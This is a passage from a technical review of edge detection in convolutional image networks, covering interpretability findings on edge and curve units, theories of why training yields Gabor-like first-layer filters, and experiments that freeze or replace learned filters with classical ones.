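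The ordinary VGG network's accuracy fell from 83 to 33 percent on negative images. This drop would not be expected if the network based its decisions mainly on edges regardless of polarity and colour, so the ordinary networks use information that a classical edge map discards. However, the versions with edge units kept between 84 and 99 percent of the ordinary networks' accuracy, so most of the task can be done without absolute colour.

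The edge units did not always detect edges better. In the ResNet, they scored 81 percent on the edge-against-noise test, compared with 87 percent for the ordinary network's second layer. Their responses were more consistent across colours, and Le and Kayal found that this consistency was strongly associated with accuracy on negatives. However, the comparison covers only a few kinds of network, and the absolute value improves both measures.

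### Two definitions of an edge detector

The two groups disagree less than their wording suggests. The Circuits researchers call a Gabor filter an edge detector because it responds to edges, while Le and Kayal reserve the term for a unit that responds to every edge of a given orientation. Both accept that one first-layer filter misses many edges and describe a later layer that combines several filters to find more.

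A Sobel filter also fails the stricter definition of an edge detector, because its response to one polarity is negative. A full Sobel program solves the polarity problem but usually works on a greyscale image. If it converts colour to grey by averaging the channels, the edge between red and green in the example above disappears before the filter runs. A classical detector could therefore fail part of Le and Kayal's test.

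The more substantial disagreement is over what training on photographs produces. InceptionV1 has units that respond to both polarities in its second layer, while the best second-layer unit in VGG-16 reached only 63 percent. Kernel size may explain some of the difference, since InceptionV1's first-layer kernels cover 7 by 7 pixels, more than VGG-16 covers after two layers. The tests also differ, and neither group applied its test to the other's network. YOLO detectors have small first-layer kernels like those of VGG-16, so units that respond to edges of any colour and polarity may well appear only in their third layer or later.

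### Units with several meanings

Edge units matter more widely because they are the most accepted example of a unit with a clear meaning. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain what happens inside trained networks, disagree about how many units have a meaning that people can describe. Olah and colleagues chose to study curve units partly because these fall between edge detectors, which most researchers accept, and units for ears or cars, which many doubt.

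Some units clearly respond to unrelated things. One unit in a later layer of InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Feature visualisation produces each of these separately and reveals no shared shape. Such polysemantic units make circuits much harder to interpret. If a unit with five meanings connects to another with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relationships.

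Olah and colleagues traced how some units come to respond to both dogs and cars. A middle layer has a unit that responds to cars, with wheels at the bottom and windows at the top. The next layer has no separate car unit and spreads the information over several units that mainly respond to dogs. They call this superposition and suggest that it lets a network represent more features than it has units. It works as long as cars and dogs rarely appear in the same place, because later layers can then separate the two patterns of activity.

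Early layers are easier to interpret than later ones. In 2020, Olah estimated that his team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 units quite well, including about 80 percent of those in the early layers. The remaining 200 or so early units had no good explanation, and some of them may contribute to edge detection in ways that studying one unit at a time would miss.

### Sparse autoencoders and the missing curve detectors

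A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network meant to separate overlapping meanings in another network's internal outputs. It uses sparse coding to approximate all the unit outputs at one image position as a sum of a few patterns, which researchers call features. Training rewards accuracy and penalises the strength of the features, so that only a few are active at once.

Suppose unit A responds to two curve orientations and unit B responds only to the first. Outputs of (1, 1) then indicate the first orientation, and outputs of (1, 0) indicate the second. An autoencoder can learn these two patterns as separate features, although A's output alone doesn't distinguish the two orientations.

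Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied the method to the same five early layers, with two to eight times as many features as units. The ten known curve units leave gaps between some orientations. The autoencoder found features that closely match these units and others that fill several of the gaps. So the network represents curves at the orientations in those filled gaps through combinations of units.

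Gorton also used the autoencoder to split several ambiguous units. One, which responds to curves at two very different orientations, split mainly into two single-curve features and a remaining double-curve feature. With a stronger penalty, the single-curve features grew and the double-curve feature shrank, which suggests that the double-curve feature existed partly because the autoencoder had failed to separate the two curves. A boundary unit that responds most to fur on one side split into a general boundary feature and a fur-specific one. A second-layer unit that the Circuits researchers could not classify combined gradual changes in brightness, colour contrasts and complex Gabors. Counting only the units with a visible edge-detecting role can therefore underestimate how much edge information a layer contains.

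These are selected examples, and Gorton describes the work as a very early report. The original autoencoders for the two later layers each covered only one branch of their layer, a subset of units with the same kernel size. When Gorton trained another autoencoder on the whole fifth layer, many features were spread across several branches, though the curve features were among the most concentrated. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) continued this work on the same classifier.

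### Similar work on detectors

No one seems to have published a comparable catalogue of edge, curve and boundary units for a standard object detector. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* describes sparse autoencoders as understudied even for vision networks in general, and it tests them on image-embedding, multimodal and image-generating models.

In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) studied a ConvNeXt classifier of aircraft types. Several features corresponded to parts such as landing gear and cabin windows, while others mixed different parts. Sharma tested how eight selected features affected the classifier by switching them off and by blurring the matching parts of the image. Gorton's study has no such causal check. But Sharma's features came from the last stage of the network, far from any edge filters,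 and the images were already cropped to the aircraft.

Driving models are closer to detectors because they must respond to vehicles and people. *Driving the Wrong Way* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders to look for separate concepts inside models that drive directly from sensor data. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) applies sparse feature learning to a single-camera model, and notes that it had been unclear whether the approach would reveal useful structure in such models. Both papers deal more with driving decisions than with early vision.

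The closest work on detectors is L-CRP, a method from *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations* (2022). It estimates how much each internal concept contributed to a particular detection and where in the image that concept appeared. The paper uses it to measure how far detectors rely on an object's surroundings, but the same method could show whether edge or boundary units contribute to a predicted box.

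Until someone does this, the case for detectors depends on the units they inherit from trained classifiers, and detector training may change those units. For example, the high-low frequency units in the ResNet that the Circuits researchers examined are in the second group of blocks, which DETR's code does not freeze.

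## Why training produces edge-like filters

The edge-like filters in the first layers of trained classifiers have two main explanations. One is that gradient descent finds edge filters because detecting edges reduces the network's error in recognising objects. The other is that the statistics of photographs and the way gradient descent works would produce these filters whatever task the network was learning.

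These explanations lead to different predictions. If the filters appear because they are useful, a network should do worse without them, and a network trained on a meaningless task should learn different filters. If they result from image statistics, they should depend heavily on the training images and little on the task.

### Sparse coding of natural images

The older evidence for the second explanation comes from a model that had nothing to recognise. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, described patches of 16 by 16 pixels as weighted sums of 192 patterns. Sparse coding with a fixed dictionary only has to find the weights, but this model also learned the patterns. Training minimised the following cost, given here without a scaling constant:

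E = (squared error of the reconstruction) + c · Σ ln(1 + aᵢ²)

Here aᵢ is the weight of pattern i, and c sets the importance of the second term, which favours descriptions that use few patterns. For example, two weights of 1 give 2 · ln 2 = 1.39, while a single weight of √2, which has the same sum of squares, gives only ln 3 = 1.10.

The patches came from ten photographs of landscapes in the American northwest. After about 400,000 presentations, most of the patterns were small oriented stripes, which together covered a range of positions, orientations and widths.

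Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the patterns that account for most of the variation among patches, instead produces mostly waves that extend across the whole patch. Olshausen and Field note that these patterns look the same for artificial images that contain the same frequencies at the same strengths as the original images but with random phases. The artificial images have no sharp edges because their waves don't line up. PCA uses only the correlations between pairs of pixels, which are not enough to describe an edge.

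### Similarity to the visual cortex

The learned patterns resemble the preferred stimuli of simple cells, neurons in the primary visual cortex that respond to edges and bars of one orientation in a small part of the visual field. On average, the patterns were 1.3 times as long as they were wide, compared with about 2 for simple cells. They covered a frequency range of 1.1 octaves (an octave is a doubling of frequency), compared with about 1.5 in simple cells. Olshausen and Field did not account for other properties of simple cells, such as their preference for one direction of motion.

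Many different learning rules produce similar edge filters. According to *Nonlinear Hebbian learning as a unifying principle in receptive field formation* (2016), many other choices of how the model neurons respond would have given similar results without the sparse-coding assumption. Finding edge filters in both brains and neural networks therefore does not show that they are the best solution for vision, or that the same process produced them.

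A network can also resemble the visual cortex without training. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) compared small convolutional networks with human brain scans. An untrained network's responses matched those of the primary visual cortex slightly better than those of a network trained with backpropagation did.

### The energy profile of a first layer

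Chowers and Weiss (2022), in *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?*, tested the usefulness explanation on modern classifiers. To compare the first layers of different networks, they defined an energy profile, which measures how sensitive a set of filters is to each principal component of the training patches. For filters w₁ to w_K and a component uᵢ, the sensitivity is

eᵢ = √((1/K) · Σₖ (wₖ · uᵢ)²)

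For patches of three pixels in a row, the principal components are roughly an average (1, 1, 1)/√3, a slope (−1, 0, 1)/√2 and a bar (−1, 2, −1)/√6. The edge filter (−1, 0, 1) responds only to the slope, with a value of √2, and the blur (1, 1, 1) responds only to the average, with a value of √3. Together, the two filters therefore have an energy profile of 1.22 for the average, 1 for the slope and 0 for the bar.

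The principal components of real image patches are close to waves of different frequencies, so a layer's profile across them shows which frequencies it amplifies. Random starting filters have a nearly flat profile. After training, the profile peaks at intermediate frequencies and is low at very low and very high ones.

The table gives the correlations between profiles, mostly for the classifier VGG11. CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes instead of 10, and CelebA contains images of faces.

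| Profiles compared | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different random starting weights | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Different numbers of first-layer filters | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| VGG11 and ResNet18 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Trained and initial weights | −0.13 | −0.04 | −0.18 |
| True and random labels | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.96 |

A high correlation doesn't mean that the individual filters look alike. Any rotation of the filter set replaces each filter with a mixture of all of them but leaves the profile unchanged. Rotating a large set of clean edge filters at random would produce filters that look like noise but have exactly the same profile. The measure therefore shows that training reliably changes the frequencies a layer responds to, but not that it produces edge filters.

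### Random labels and frozen random filters

The last row of the table is hard to explain by the usefulness of edge-like filters for recognition. With random labels, one photograph of a dog might be labelled a ship and the next a frog, so the network can only memorise its training images. No filters should be especially good for recognising such categories, but the first layer still developed almost the same profile as with true labels.

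Chowers and Weiss also trained VGG networks of several depths on CIFAR-10 with the first layer frozen at its random starting weights. The deeper networks reached about the same accuracy as fully trained ones, on both training and validation images. The later layers evidently compensated for the random filters. This is plausible because a standard VGG first layer has 64 filters and each 3×3 colour filter covers only 27 numbers, so even random filters pass on most of the information in a patch. A network with fewer first-layer filters might compensate less well.

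In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) proved for idealised images that training on random labels aligns the principal components of the first-layer weights with those of the image patches. The proof relies on symmetry, because with random labels only the images themselves can distinguish one direction from another. They observed the same alignment with true labels, and suggest that this is because a 3-by-3-pixel patch contains almost no information about what the whole image shows.

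In their experiments, networks first trained on random labels often learned a second set of images faster than networks trained from scratch. In a small network, they obtained almost the same speed-up by drawing new random filters with the same covariance as the learned ones. A learned first layer may therefore speed up training even when a network can eventually do as well without one.

### How gradient descent leads towards whitening

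To explain the energy profile, Chowers and Weiss analysed a much simpler network. It has one convolutional layer and no ReLU, and its output is the sum of the filters' average responses over the image. In this network, gradient descent changes each principal component of the average filter separately. If w is the filter's weight on one component, a training step is

w ← (1 − ηλ²) · w + ηb

Starting from zero, the weight on a component after t training steps is b · (1 − (1 − ηλ²)ᵗ)/λ², where η is the learning rate, λ is the component's typical strength in the training patches, and b is its correlation with the labels.

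The labels affect this result only through b. If a component has no real relation to the labels, b contains only chance correlations from the finite training set, and their typical size is proportional to λ. With the constants dropped, the energy profile is then

e ∝ (1 − (1 − ηλ²)ᵗ)/λ

This depends on the images, the learning rate and the length of training, but not on what the labels mean. The table shows the result for η = 0.1 and three components.

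| Training steps | Strong component (λ = 2) | Weaker component (λ = 0.5) | Very weak component (λ = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 1.84 | 0.49 |
| No limit | 0.50 | 2.00 | 20.00 |

In photographs, gradual variation is strong and fine detail is weak. The network becomes sensitive to the gradual variation first and to weaker components later. After 100 steps, it is most sensitive to the middle component, much as the trained classifiers are most sensitive to intermediate frequencies.

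With unlimited training, the sensitivity approaches 1/λ, so every component produces a response of the same typical strength. This effect, called whitening, removes the correlation between responses at different places in the image.

A two-pixel example shows how this process can turn a blur into an edge filter. Neighbouring pixels are usually similar, so their average is a strong component and their difference is a weak one. In this example, λ is 2 for the average, (1, 1)/√2, and 0.5 for the difference, (−1, 1)/√2. After one step, a filter with the sensitivities in the table has weights of 0.11 and 0.18, which is a blur. After 100 steps, its weights are −0.95 and 1.66. They now have opposite signs, as in an edge filter, although nothing in the training rewarded finding edges.

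### How well the formula fits real classifiers

Chowers and Weiss compared the formula with trained networks that do have ReLUs and many layers. The formula's correlation with the measured profiles averaged 0.94 on CIFAR-10, 0.96 on CelebA and 0.90 for five ImageNet models. But they chose the number of steps t that gave the best fit, so this is a weaker test than predicting the profile in advance.

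In one test, the learned filters in real first layers partly whitened their input. In the original colour images, the correlation between values 10 pixels apart was above 0.5, and random filters left it almost unchanged. Learned filters reduced it to about 0.2, while perfect whitening would reduce it to zero.

In two further experiments, they changed the data. In the first, they amplified a single principal component in every training patch, and the formula still fitted after they adjusted its λ. In the second, they sorted the CIFAR-10 images by the strength of one component and divided them into ten new classes, so the labels now depended on the contents of small patches. For the component they show, the 15th of 27, the correlation between the profiles for these labels and for random labels fell to about zero.

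The task can therefore change the first layer, but ordinary object classes seem to have little effect because they are almost uncorrelated with individual patch components.

### Why the filters become localised

Whitening alone does not explain the small oriented stripes in AlexNet. In the linear network, every filter changes by the same amount at each step, so training cannot produce filters with different orientations. The formula also uses only correlations between pairs of pixels, which Olshausen and Field found were not enough to produce edge-like filters.

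Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks*, showed that the training images can cause filters to become localised. They generated artificial images with sharp borders between light and dark regions and trained a two-layer network to tell finer patterns from coarser ones. Each of its 100 hidden units saw the whole image, but about half of them developed weights concentrated in one small area. When the researchers repeated the training on blurry random images with the same correlations between pairs of pixels, no localised filters appeared. The whitening formula would give the same energy profile for both sets of images, so it cannot explain the difference.

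The blurry images followed a Gaussian distribution, which pairwise correlations describe completely. Edges make images non-Gaussian. An edge filter typically gives values near zero on most patches of a photograph and very large values on a few, and these large values are more common than in a Gaussian distribution. Independent component analysis (ICA), a method that looks for weighted sums with strongly non-Gaussian values, also finds Gabor-like filters in photographs.

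Ricci, Bardone and Goldt (2025), in *Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs*, followed the first layers of three classifiers during training on ImageNet. The filter responses started close to Gaussian and became much less so between about 1,000 and 10,000 steps. In AlexNet, Gabor filters began to form during the same period. This timing fits the idea that classifiers pick up the same structure in images as independent component analysis (ICA), but it doesn't rule out that classification also influences the filters.

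Training on non-Gaussian images does not always produce localised filters. *Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields* (Lufkin, Saxe and Grant, 2025) derives an equation for the early training of a single ReLU unit on idealised images. One term depends only on pairwise correlations and limits the size of the weights. The other depends on the distribution of individual pixel values and determines whether the weights become localised. Pixels with only two values, such as black and white, favour localisation most. The theory correctly predicted that localisation would fail for certain non-Gaussian images. Both studies used a task in which the classes differ in their fine structure, and the theory describes a localised bump, not an oriented edge. They explain why a filter covers a small area better than they explain why it has opposite signs on its two sides.

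### Training without labels

The training task can also affect whether filters become localised. In *A Theory of Contrastive Learning with Natural Images*, Torralba and Weiss (2026) studied contrastive learning, which uses no labels. It trains a network to produce similar outputs for altered copies of the same image and different outputs for different images. For a simple one-layer network and simple alterations, such as shifted crops and brightness changes, they proved that an optimal solution consists of filters with waves across their whole width and height, followed by partial whitening. This holds for any set of images with the same statistics at every position, including pure noise.

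Torralba and Weiss then trained such networks on photographs and artificial images, and the first-layer filters became waves, as predicted. When the alterations also included crops of varying size and shape and stronger colour changes, the filters became much more localised. The photographs were the same, so the difference must have come from the task. They suggest that localised filters respond more consistently to the altered copies. This supports a limited version of the usefulness explanation, in which image statistics determine the filters' range of frequencies and the task affects their shape.

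### What first-layer filters reveal about the training images

If first-layer filters depend mainly on image statistics, they should reveal properties of the training images. *Scratching the Surface* (Jorgenson, Heine and colleagues, 2026) reports that the sharpness, noisiness and colour distribution of the training images all show up in the first-layer filters of several standard networks. The paper's mathematical explanation is that training updates to the first layer can be much simpler than those to deeper layers. *Testing predictions of representation cost theory with CNNs* (Godfrey, Bishoff and colleagues, 2022) similarly traces the sensitivity of convolutional networks to low frequencies back to the images, which vary mostly at low and middle frequencies.

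These results also make it less surprising that some classifiers have few edge-like filters. In *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution*, the first layers of small networks trained on CIFAR-10 contained patches of opposing colours instead of oriented stripes. On a measure of how Gabor-like the filters were, filters from ordinary training scored 1.99 and random filters scored 1.73, with standard deviations of about 0.5. This doesn't contradict the consistent energy profiles that Chowers and Weiss measured on the same dataset, because a layer can become more sensitive to certain frequencies without any of its filters looking like a Gabor filter.

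### The argument from gradients

*Mechanism of feature learning in convolutional neural networks* gives the task a larger role, proposing that the filters in each layer come to emphasise the changes to a patch that most affect the network's output. To test this, the researchers calculated the gradient of the output with respect to each patch and averaged the pairwise products of its entries across patches. The resulting matrix had a correlation above 0.9 with the covariance of the filters in every layer of AlexNet.

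This match is partly built in, because a change to a patch can affect the output only through the filters, so the gradients are combinations of the filter weights. But the correlation was lower before training, so the arithmetic does not explain all of it. The paper's experiment with kernel machines, which have no filters, provides more independent evidence. After the machines were trained on photographs of house numbers, the same gradient calculation produced edge detectors, which also picked out edges in ImageNet photographs. The researchers conclude that edge detectors come from the nature of the task and not from a particular architecture.

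The house-number experiment supports the second half of that conclusion better than the first. It changed the architecture but kept natural images and meaningful labels, so it can't separate the effect of the images from that of the labels. Even a network trained on random labels has some inputs that affect its output more than others, so the gradient account can describe how the filters form without showing that they help the network recognise objects.

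### Whether the explanation extends to detectors

All these experiments used classifiers, kernel machines or simpler models, not object detectors. They show that edge-like filters can appear even when a model doesn't need them, so finding such filters in a detector is weak evidence that it relies on them. If the detector has a pretrained backbone, the filters may have come from a classifier that could have done equally well with random filters.

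The argument is less certain for a detector trained from scratch, because the whitening formula assumes that small patches are almost uncorrelated with the labels. This is reasonable when one label describes a whole photograph, but a detector has to predict where the sides of each object are, and a patch on the object's outline may help it do so. The correlation could still average out to zero, because either side of an outline can be the brighter one. It would be straightforward to measure the correlation on a detector's training data, and to compare the energy profiles of detectors trained with correct boxes and with randomly placed ones.

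The result for frozen random filters may not fully apply to object detectors either. Chowers and Weiss tested it on 32-by-32-pixel images, and their network only had to name the object. Later layers can recover a class from random filter responses, but they might recover the position of an outline less precisely.

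## Replacing, freezing and adding filters

Researchers have tested classical filters inside networks in two main ways. Some replace the filters of a trained network and change nothing else, which shows how well the remaining layers work with the substitutes. Others fix the filters before training, so the remaining layers can adapt to them. Filters that work poorly as replacements in a trained network can work well when they are fixed before training. Nearly all of this work uses image classifiers.

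### Replacing thousands of filters with eight

ConvNeXt V2 Tiny, an image classifier, has 6,624 depthwise filters of 7 by 7 pixels. In *The Quest for Universal Master Key Filters in DS-CNNs*, Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of patterns that could replace them all.

1. They collected depthwise filters from published classifiers and, as in their earlier clustering work, used an autoencoder to compress each one to a single number between 0 and 1.
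2. They decoded 50 numbers spread over that range, which gave 50 candidate filters.
3. They replaced every filter in ConvNeXt V2 Tiny with a scaled and shifted copy of the closest candidate.
4. They then removed candidates one at a time. In each round they tried leaving out every remaining candidate, measured the accuracy, and dropped the one that mattered least.
5. Accuracy stayed fairly stable until about ten candidates remained. They took the best ten, added four similar candidates around each, and repeated the search. It ended with eight filters, just before accuracy fell steeply.

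The replacement for a trained filter f is a·g + b, where g is a candidate with average 0 and length 1, a scales it and b shifts it. The best a is the sum of the products of corresponding weights in f and g, and the best b is the average of f. For example, if g is the single row (−1, 0, 1)/√2 and f is (1, 2, 5), then a is 2.83, b is 2.67, and the replacement is (0.67, 2.67, 4.67). Adding b to every weight is the same as adding a uniform blur, so each replacement is a mixture of one of the eight patterns and a blur.

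The table shows accuracy on ImageNet. For the last column, the researchers froze the eight patterns and trained the rest of the network.

| Classifier | Original | Eight filters, no retraining | Trained around the eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt V2 Pico | 80.3% | 73.1% | 80.2% |
| ConvNeXt V2 Tiny | 83.0% | 76.7% | 82.7% |
| ConvNeXt V2 Base | 84.9% | 79.3% | 84.6% |
| ConvNeXt V2 Large | 85.8% | 81.2% | 85.4% |
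| ConvNeXt V2 Huge | 86.3% | 82.8% | – |
| HorNet Tiny | 82.3% | 76.0% | 81.8% |

The search used only ConvNeXt V2 Tiny, but the eight filters worked about as well in HorNet, which has a substantially different design, so their success is not specific to one network.

With eight random filters instead, the ConvNeXt networks scored about 0.1 percent, the same as guessing among 1,000 classes. Babaiee and colleagues take this as strong evidence that trained filters converge on the eight patterns. It is weaker evidence than it seems, because by a rough calculation the best of eight random 7×7 patterns captures only about 7 percent of the variation in a trained filter. ConvNeXt V2 Tiny also scored only 1.0 percent with ten candidates spread evenly over the autoencoder's range, although the autoencoder had learned that range from trained filters. A set probably fails if it lacks even one or two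 of the common shapes.

### Formulas in place of learned filters

Six of the eight filters are edge-like because they resemble first derivatives. Four roughly subtract a pixel from its neighbour, with one filter for each side, and the other two compare wider areas to the left and right or above and below. The seventh filter sharpens by exaggerating the difference between a pixel and its surroundings, and the eighth smooths.

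Lindeberg, Babaiee and Kiasari (2025), in *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters*, replaced all eight with formulas from scale-space theory. This branch of classical image processing studies images at different degrees of blur, and derives Gaussian smoothing and its derivatives from a short list of assumptions about what a vision system should do. The weights of the smoothing filter along one axis are

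T(n) = e^(−σ²) · Iₙ(σ²)

where n is the distance from the centre, σ sets the width, and Iₙ is a standard function called the modified Bessel function. This is a version of the bell curve designed for pixel grids. For σ = 0.6, close to the fitted value, the weights are 0.01, 0.13, 0.72, 0.13 and 0.01. In two dimensions the centre pixel gets 0.72² = 52 percent of the total weight, so the filter smooths only slightly. The derivative filters take differences between neighbouring values of such a smoothed pattern. With no smoothing at all, the four narrow ones would reduce to the weights −1 and 1, the crudest estimate of the image gradient.

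Lindeberg and colleagues tried six ways of choosing the widths. Without retraining, the best one gave ConvNeXt V2 Tiny an accuracy of 65.7 percent, 11 points below the eight learned filters. When they froze the formula-based filters and trained the rest of the network, accuracy averaged over three runs was 82.5 percent, compared with 82.7 for the eight learned filters and 82.8 for the ordinary network. Training the widths as well raised accuracy only to 82.6 percent. Small errors in the filter shapes therefore reduced accuracy much less when the other layers could adapt to them.

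The network with formula-based filters still depended on training. The researchers gave each channel whichever of the eight filters most closely matched its filter in a fully trained network, and the other weights started from pretrained values. The result shows that classical formulas can supply the shapes of the filters, but not that an engineer could have assigned the filters to channels without training a network first.

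### How many of the filters are edge filters

Six of the eight patterns are edge-like, but the network uses them for a minority of its channels. The totals below are from counts by Lindeberg and colleagues.

| Type of filter | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothing | 4,176 | 63% |
| First derivative (six patterns) | 1,533 | 23% |
| Sharpening | 915 | 14% |

Most of the spatial filtering in this classifier is therefore not edge detection. Among the derivative filters, 1,080 measure change from top to bottom and 453 from left to right.

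The label "smoothing" can include centre-surround filters as well as blurs, because the match allows any constant b and so cannot tell the two apart. The earlier clustering has the same weakness. This probably explains why it found centre-surround shapes to be the most common type in the same network. Some of the 4,176 filters may therefore respond near edges, though none has the positive and negative sides of an edge-like filter.

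The count is also weak evidence about the network's early layers. ConvNeXt V2 Tiny has four stages, with more channels in the later ones. According to its published layout, 288 of the 6,624 filters are in the first stage and 5,760 are in the last two. The total excludes the initial patch layer, which is not depthwise. The proportion of edge filters could be quite different in the early layers, where the input still resembles a photograph.

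### Random filters that fail and random filters that work

The collapse with eight random filters seems to contradict the earlier finding that a classifier can do well with a frozen random first layer. Gavrikov and Keuper (2023), in *The Power of Linear Combinations*, went further and froze every spatial filter in several classifiers at its random starting value. They trained only the other parts, including the 1×1 convolutions, which mix channels without using neighbouring pixels.

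On ImageNet, most of these networks lost between 3 and 8 percentage points compared with ordinary training, but ResNet-18 lost 35. Unlike the other networks, it has no 1×1 convolutions directly after its spatial filters.

A 1×1 convolution can combine existing filters into new ones, much as subtracting a blur from a shifted copy of itself gives an edge filter. With enough random filters, its trained weights can produce any filter of the same size. The result is exact only if the 1×1 convolution directly follows the layer of random filters. In real networks, normalisation and activation functions usually come between the two layers, so the result is approximate.

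Gavrikov and Keuper studied the effect without that interference by building a version of a small ResNet with a 1×1 convolution directly after every spatial one. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose as they gave it more random filters to combine. With 128 times as many filters, it reached 91.9 percent, slightly more than the 91.6 percent of the ordinary trained network.

The two results with random filters are compatible because the rest of the network could adapt to the filters in only one of the experiments. In the eight-filter experiment, the later layers had already learned to use particular responses, and the random filters produced different ones. In the frozen networks, the later layers trained on the random responses from the start. Babaiee and colleagues' main experiments do not include a ConvNeXt trained around eight random filters, which would be the fair comparison with one trained around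 their chosen eight.

Success with random filters is therefore not evidence that a network can work without edge detection. Its mixing layers may combine the random filters into edge filters, which would not be visible from inspecting the spatial filters alone.

### Networks limited to edge and line filters

Linse, Barth and Martinetz (2024), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Do Work with Pre-Defined Filters*, rebuilt ResNet18 so that every spatial filter was one of 16 fixed 3×3 edge filters. Each channel had one of these filters, followed by a ReLU and a trained 1×1 convolution. The network had 13 percent as many trainable weights as ResNet18.

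The edge-filter network reached 80.7 percent accuracy on a dataset of 102 kinds of flower with 2,040 training images. The same design with 16 frozen random filters reached 74.0 percent, and an ordinary ResNet18 reached 73.4 percent. The edge-filter network also did better than ResNet18 on aircraft models and on a mixed set of 101 categories, about equally well on cars, and worse on birds and CIFAR-10.

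The edge-filter network outperformed ResNet18 on flowers only with a classical smoothing step, which blurs the input to three shortcut connections. These connections skip every second pixel, so thin structures can disappear. Blurring raised the edge-filter network from 72.4 to 80.7 percent, but raised ResNet18 only from 73.4 to 74.4.

A follow-up, *Enhancing Generalization in Convolutional Neural Networks through Regularization* (Linse, Brückner and Martinetz, 2024), applied each of nine fixed edge and line filters to every channel. This restored the number of trainable weights to that of ResNet18, which makes the comparison fairer.

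| Spatial filters | Flowers | Birds | Aircraft | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet18 | 73.4% | 58.5% | 73.3% | 77.9% |
| Nine random, frozen | 78.8% | 60.3% | 74.6% | 79.8% |
| Nine edge and line, frozen | 84.3% | 61.3% | 79.7% | 82.6% |
| Nine random, no ReLU after the filters | 78.5% | 59.3% | 73.6% | 79.1% |
| Nine edge and line, no ReLU after the filters | 78.3% | 50.0% | 71.3% | 72.6% |

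Networks with frozen random filters beat the ordinary network on all four datasets, so some of the improvement comes from the new structure and not from edge detection. Edge and line filters added another 1 to 5.5 points. Accuracy on aircraft also varied less with edge and line filters, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points across repeated runs, compared with 3.7 points across different sets of random filters.

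The last row shows how much the edge filters depend on the ReLU that follows them. A toy task from the same paper helps explain why. The task is to decide whether an image contains more short horizontal dashes or more short vertical ones. One line filter, with rows (−1, −1, −1), (2, 2, 2) and (−1, −1, −1), gives 6 in the middle of a horizontal dash and 0 in the middle of a vertical one. The network applies a ReLU to the filter's outputs and adds them up over the whole image. It does the same with the filter turned on its side and subtracts the second total from the first. With only two trainable weights, this network can classify all 1,024 images correctly.

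Without the ReLU, the program could not tell the two kinds of image apart. The weights of each filter add up to zero, so its positive and negative responses cancel when summed over the image, apart from effects at the borders. The ReLU removes the negative responses, which lets the program count dashes. Larger networks also average their features over the image before the final decision, so the same cancellation may explain part of the drop. Random filters are less affected because their weights rarely add up to exactly zero.

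The benefit of fixed edge filters also depends on the amount of training data, and seems greatest when there are too few images to learn good filters. On the 1.28 million training images of ImageNet, the network with nine edge and line filters scored 67.6 percent, 2 points below ResNet18. A version with 18 filters and twice as many trainable weights passed ResNet18, scoring 70.2 percent. On the flower dataset, the small ConvNeXt Femto reached 77.7 percent with the eight frozen filters from ConvNeXt and 66.0 percent with ordinary training, but on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 it did slightly worse with the frozen filters.

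Linse (2025) concludes in a thesis that includes this work, *Towards Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks Through Visualization and Systematic Simplification*, that many image recognition problems don't require training the spatial filters. The experiments support that conclusion by showing that fixed edge and line filters are sufficient for good accuracy on these tasks, provided that training can set how the network combines them. They don't show whether edge detection is necessary. Good results with random filters show only that the spatial layers don't need edge filters, whether designed by an engineer or learned in training. To test necessity, a researcher would have to stop the mixing layers from rebuilding edge filters.

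### Gabor filters in the first layers

Another approach lets training adjust classical filters while keeping their general shape. In *Gabor Layers Enhance Network Robustness*, Pérez, Alfarra and colleagues (2019) replaced up to the first three layers of several classifiers with layers whose filters had to follow the Gabor formula. The orientations were fixed and evenly spaced, while training determined the widths, wavelengths, phases and strengths.

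On ordinary images, most of these networks were slightly less accurate. VGG16's accuracy fell from 92.0 to 91.4 percent on CIFAR-10 and from 67.5 to 64.5 percent on CIFAR-100. A WideResNet trained on house numbers gained 0.1 points. Early layers can therefore work with little besides Gabor filters, with a small loss of accuracy.

Gabor layers helped VGG16 resist adversarial attacks, which change an image slightly in a way calculated to cause a wrong answer. When an attack could change each colour value by up to 8 on the scale from 0 to 255, VGG16's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 23.6 percent with ordinary layers and 30.1 percent with Gabor layers. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 18.5 and 25.8 percent. But under the weakest attacks on CIFAR-100, AlexNet was slightly less accurate with Gabor layers. Le and Kayal's edge units likewise reduced ordinary accuracy somewhat, but they increased resistance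 to changes in colour.

It is doubtful that edge detection itself caused the improvement. Pérez and colleagues point to the Lipschitz constant, a limit on how much a layer can amplify a change in its input, which was usually smaller for the Gabor layers than for the ordinary ones. When the researchers added a training term that rewarded narrower filters, which lowers the constant further, robustness usually improved a little more. At its extreme, this term favours a filter with a single nonzero weight, which only copies a pixel and detects no edges. The Gabor layers also filtered each colour channel separately and added a ReLU and a 1×1 convolution. A control with the same structure but unrestricted filters would show how much the Gabor shape contributes.

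### A traffic detector with Haar-like filters

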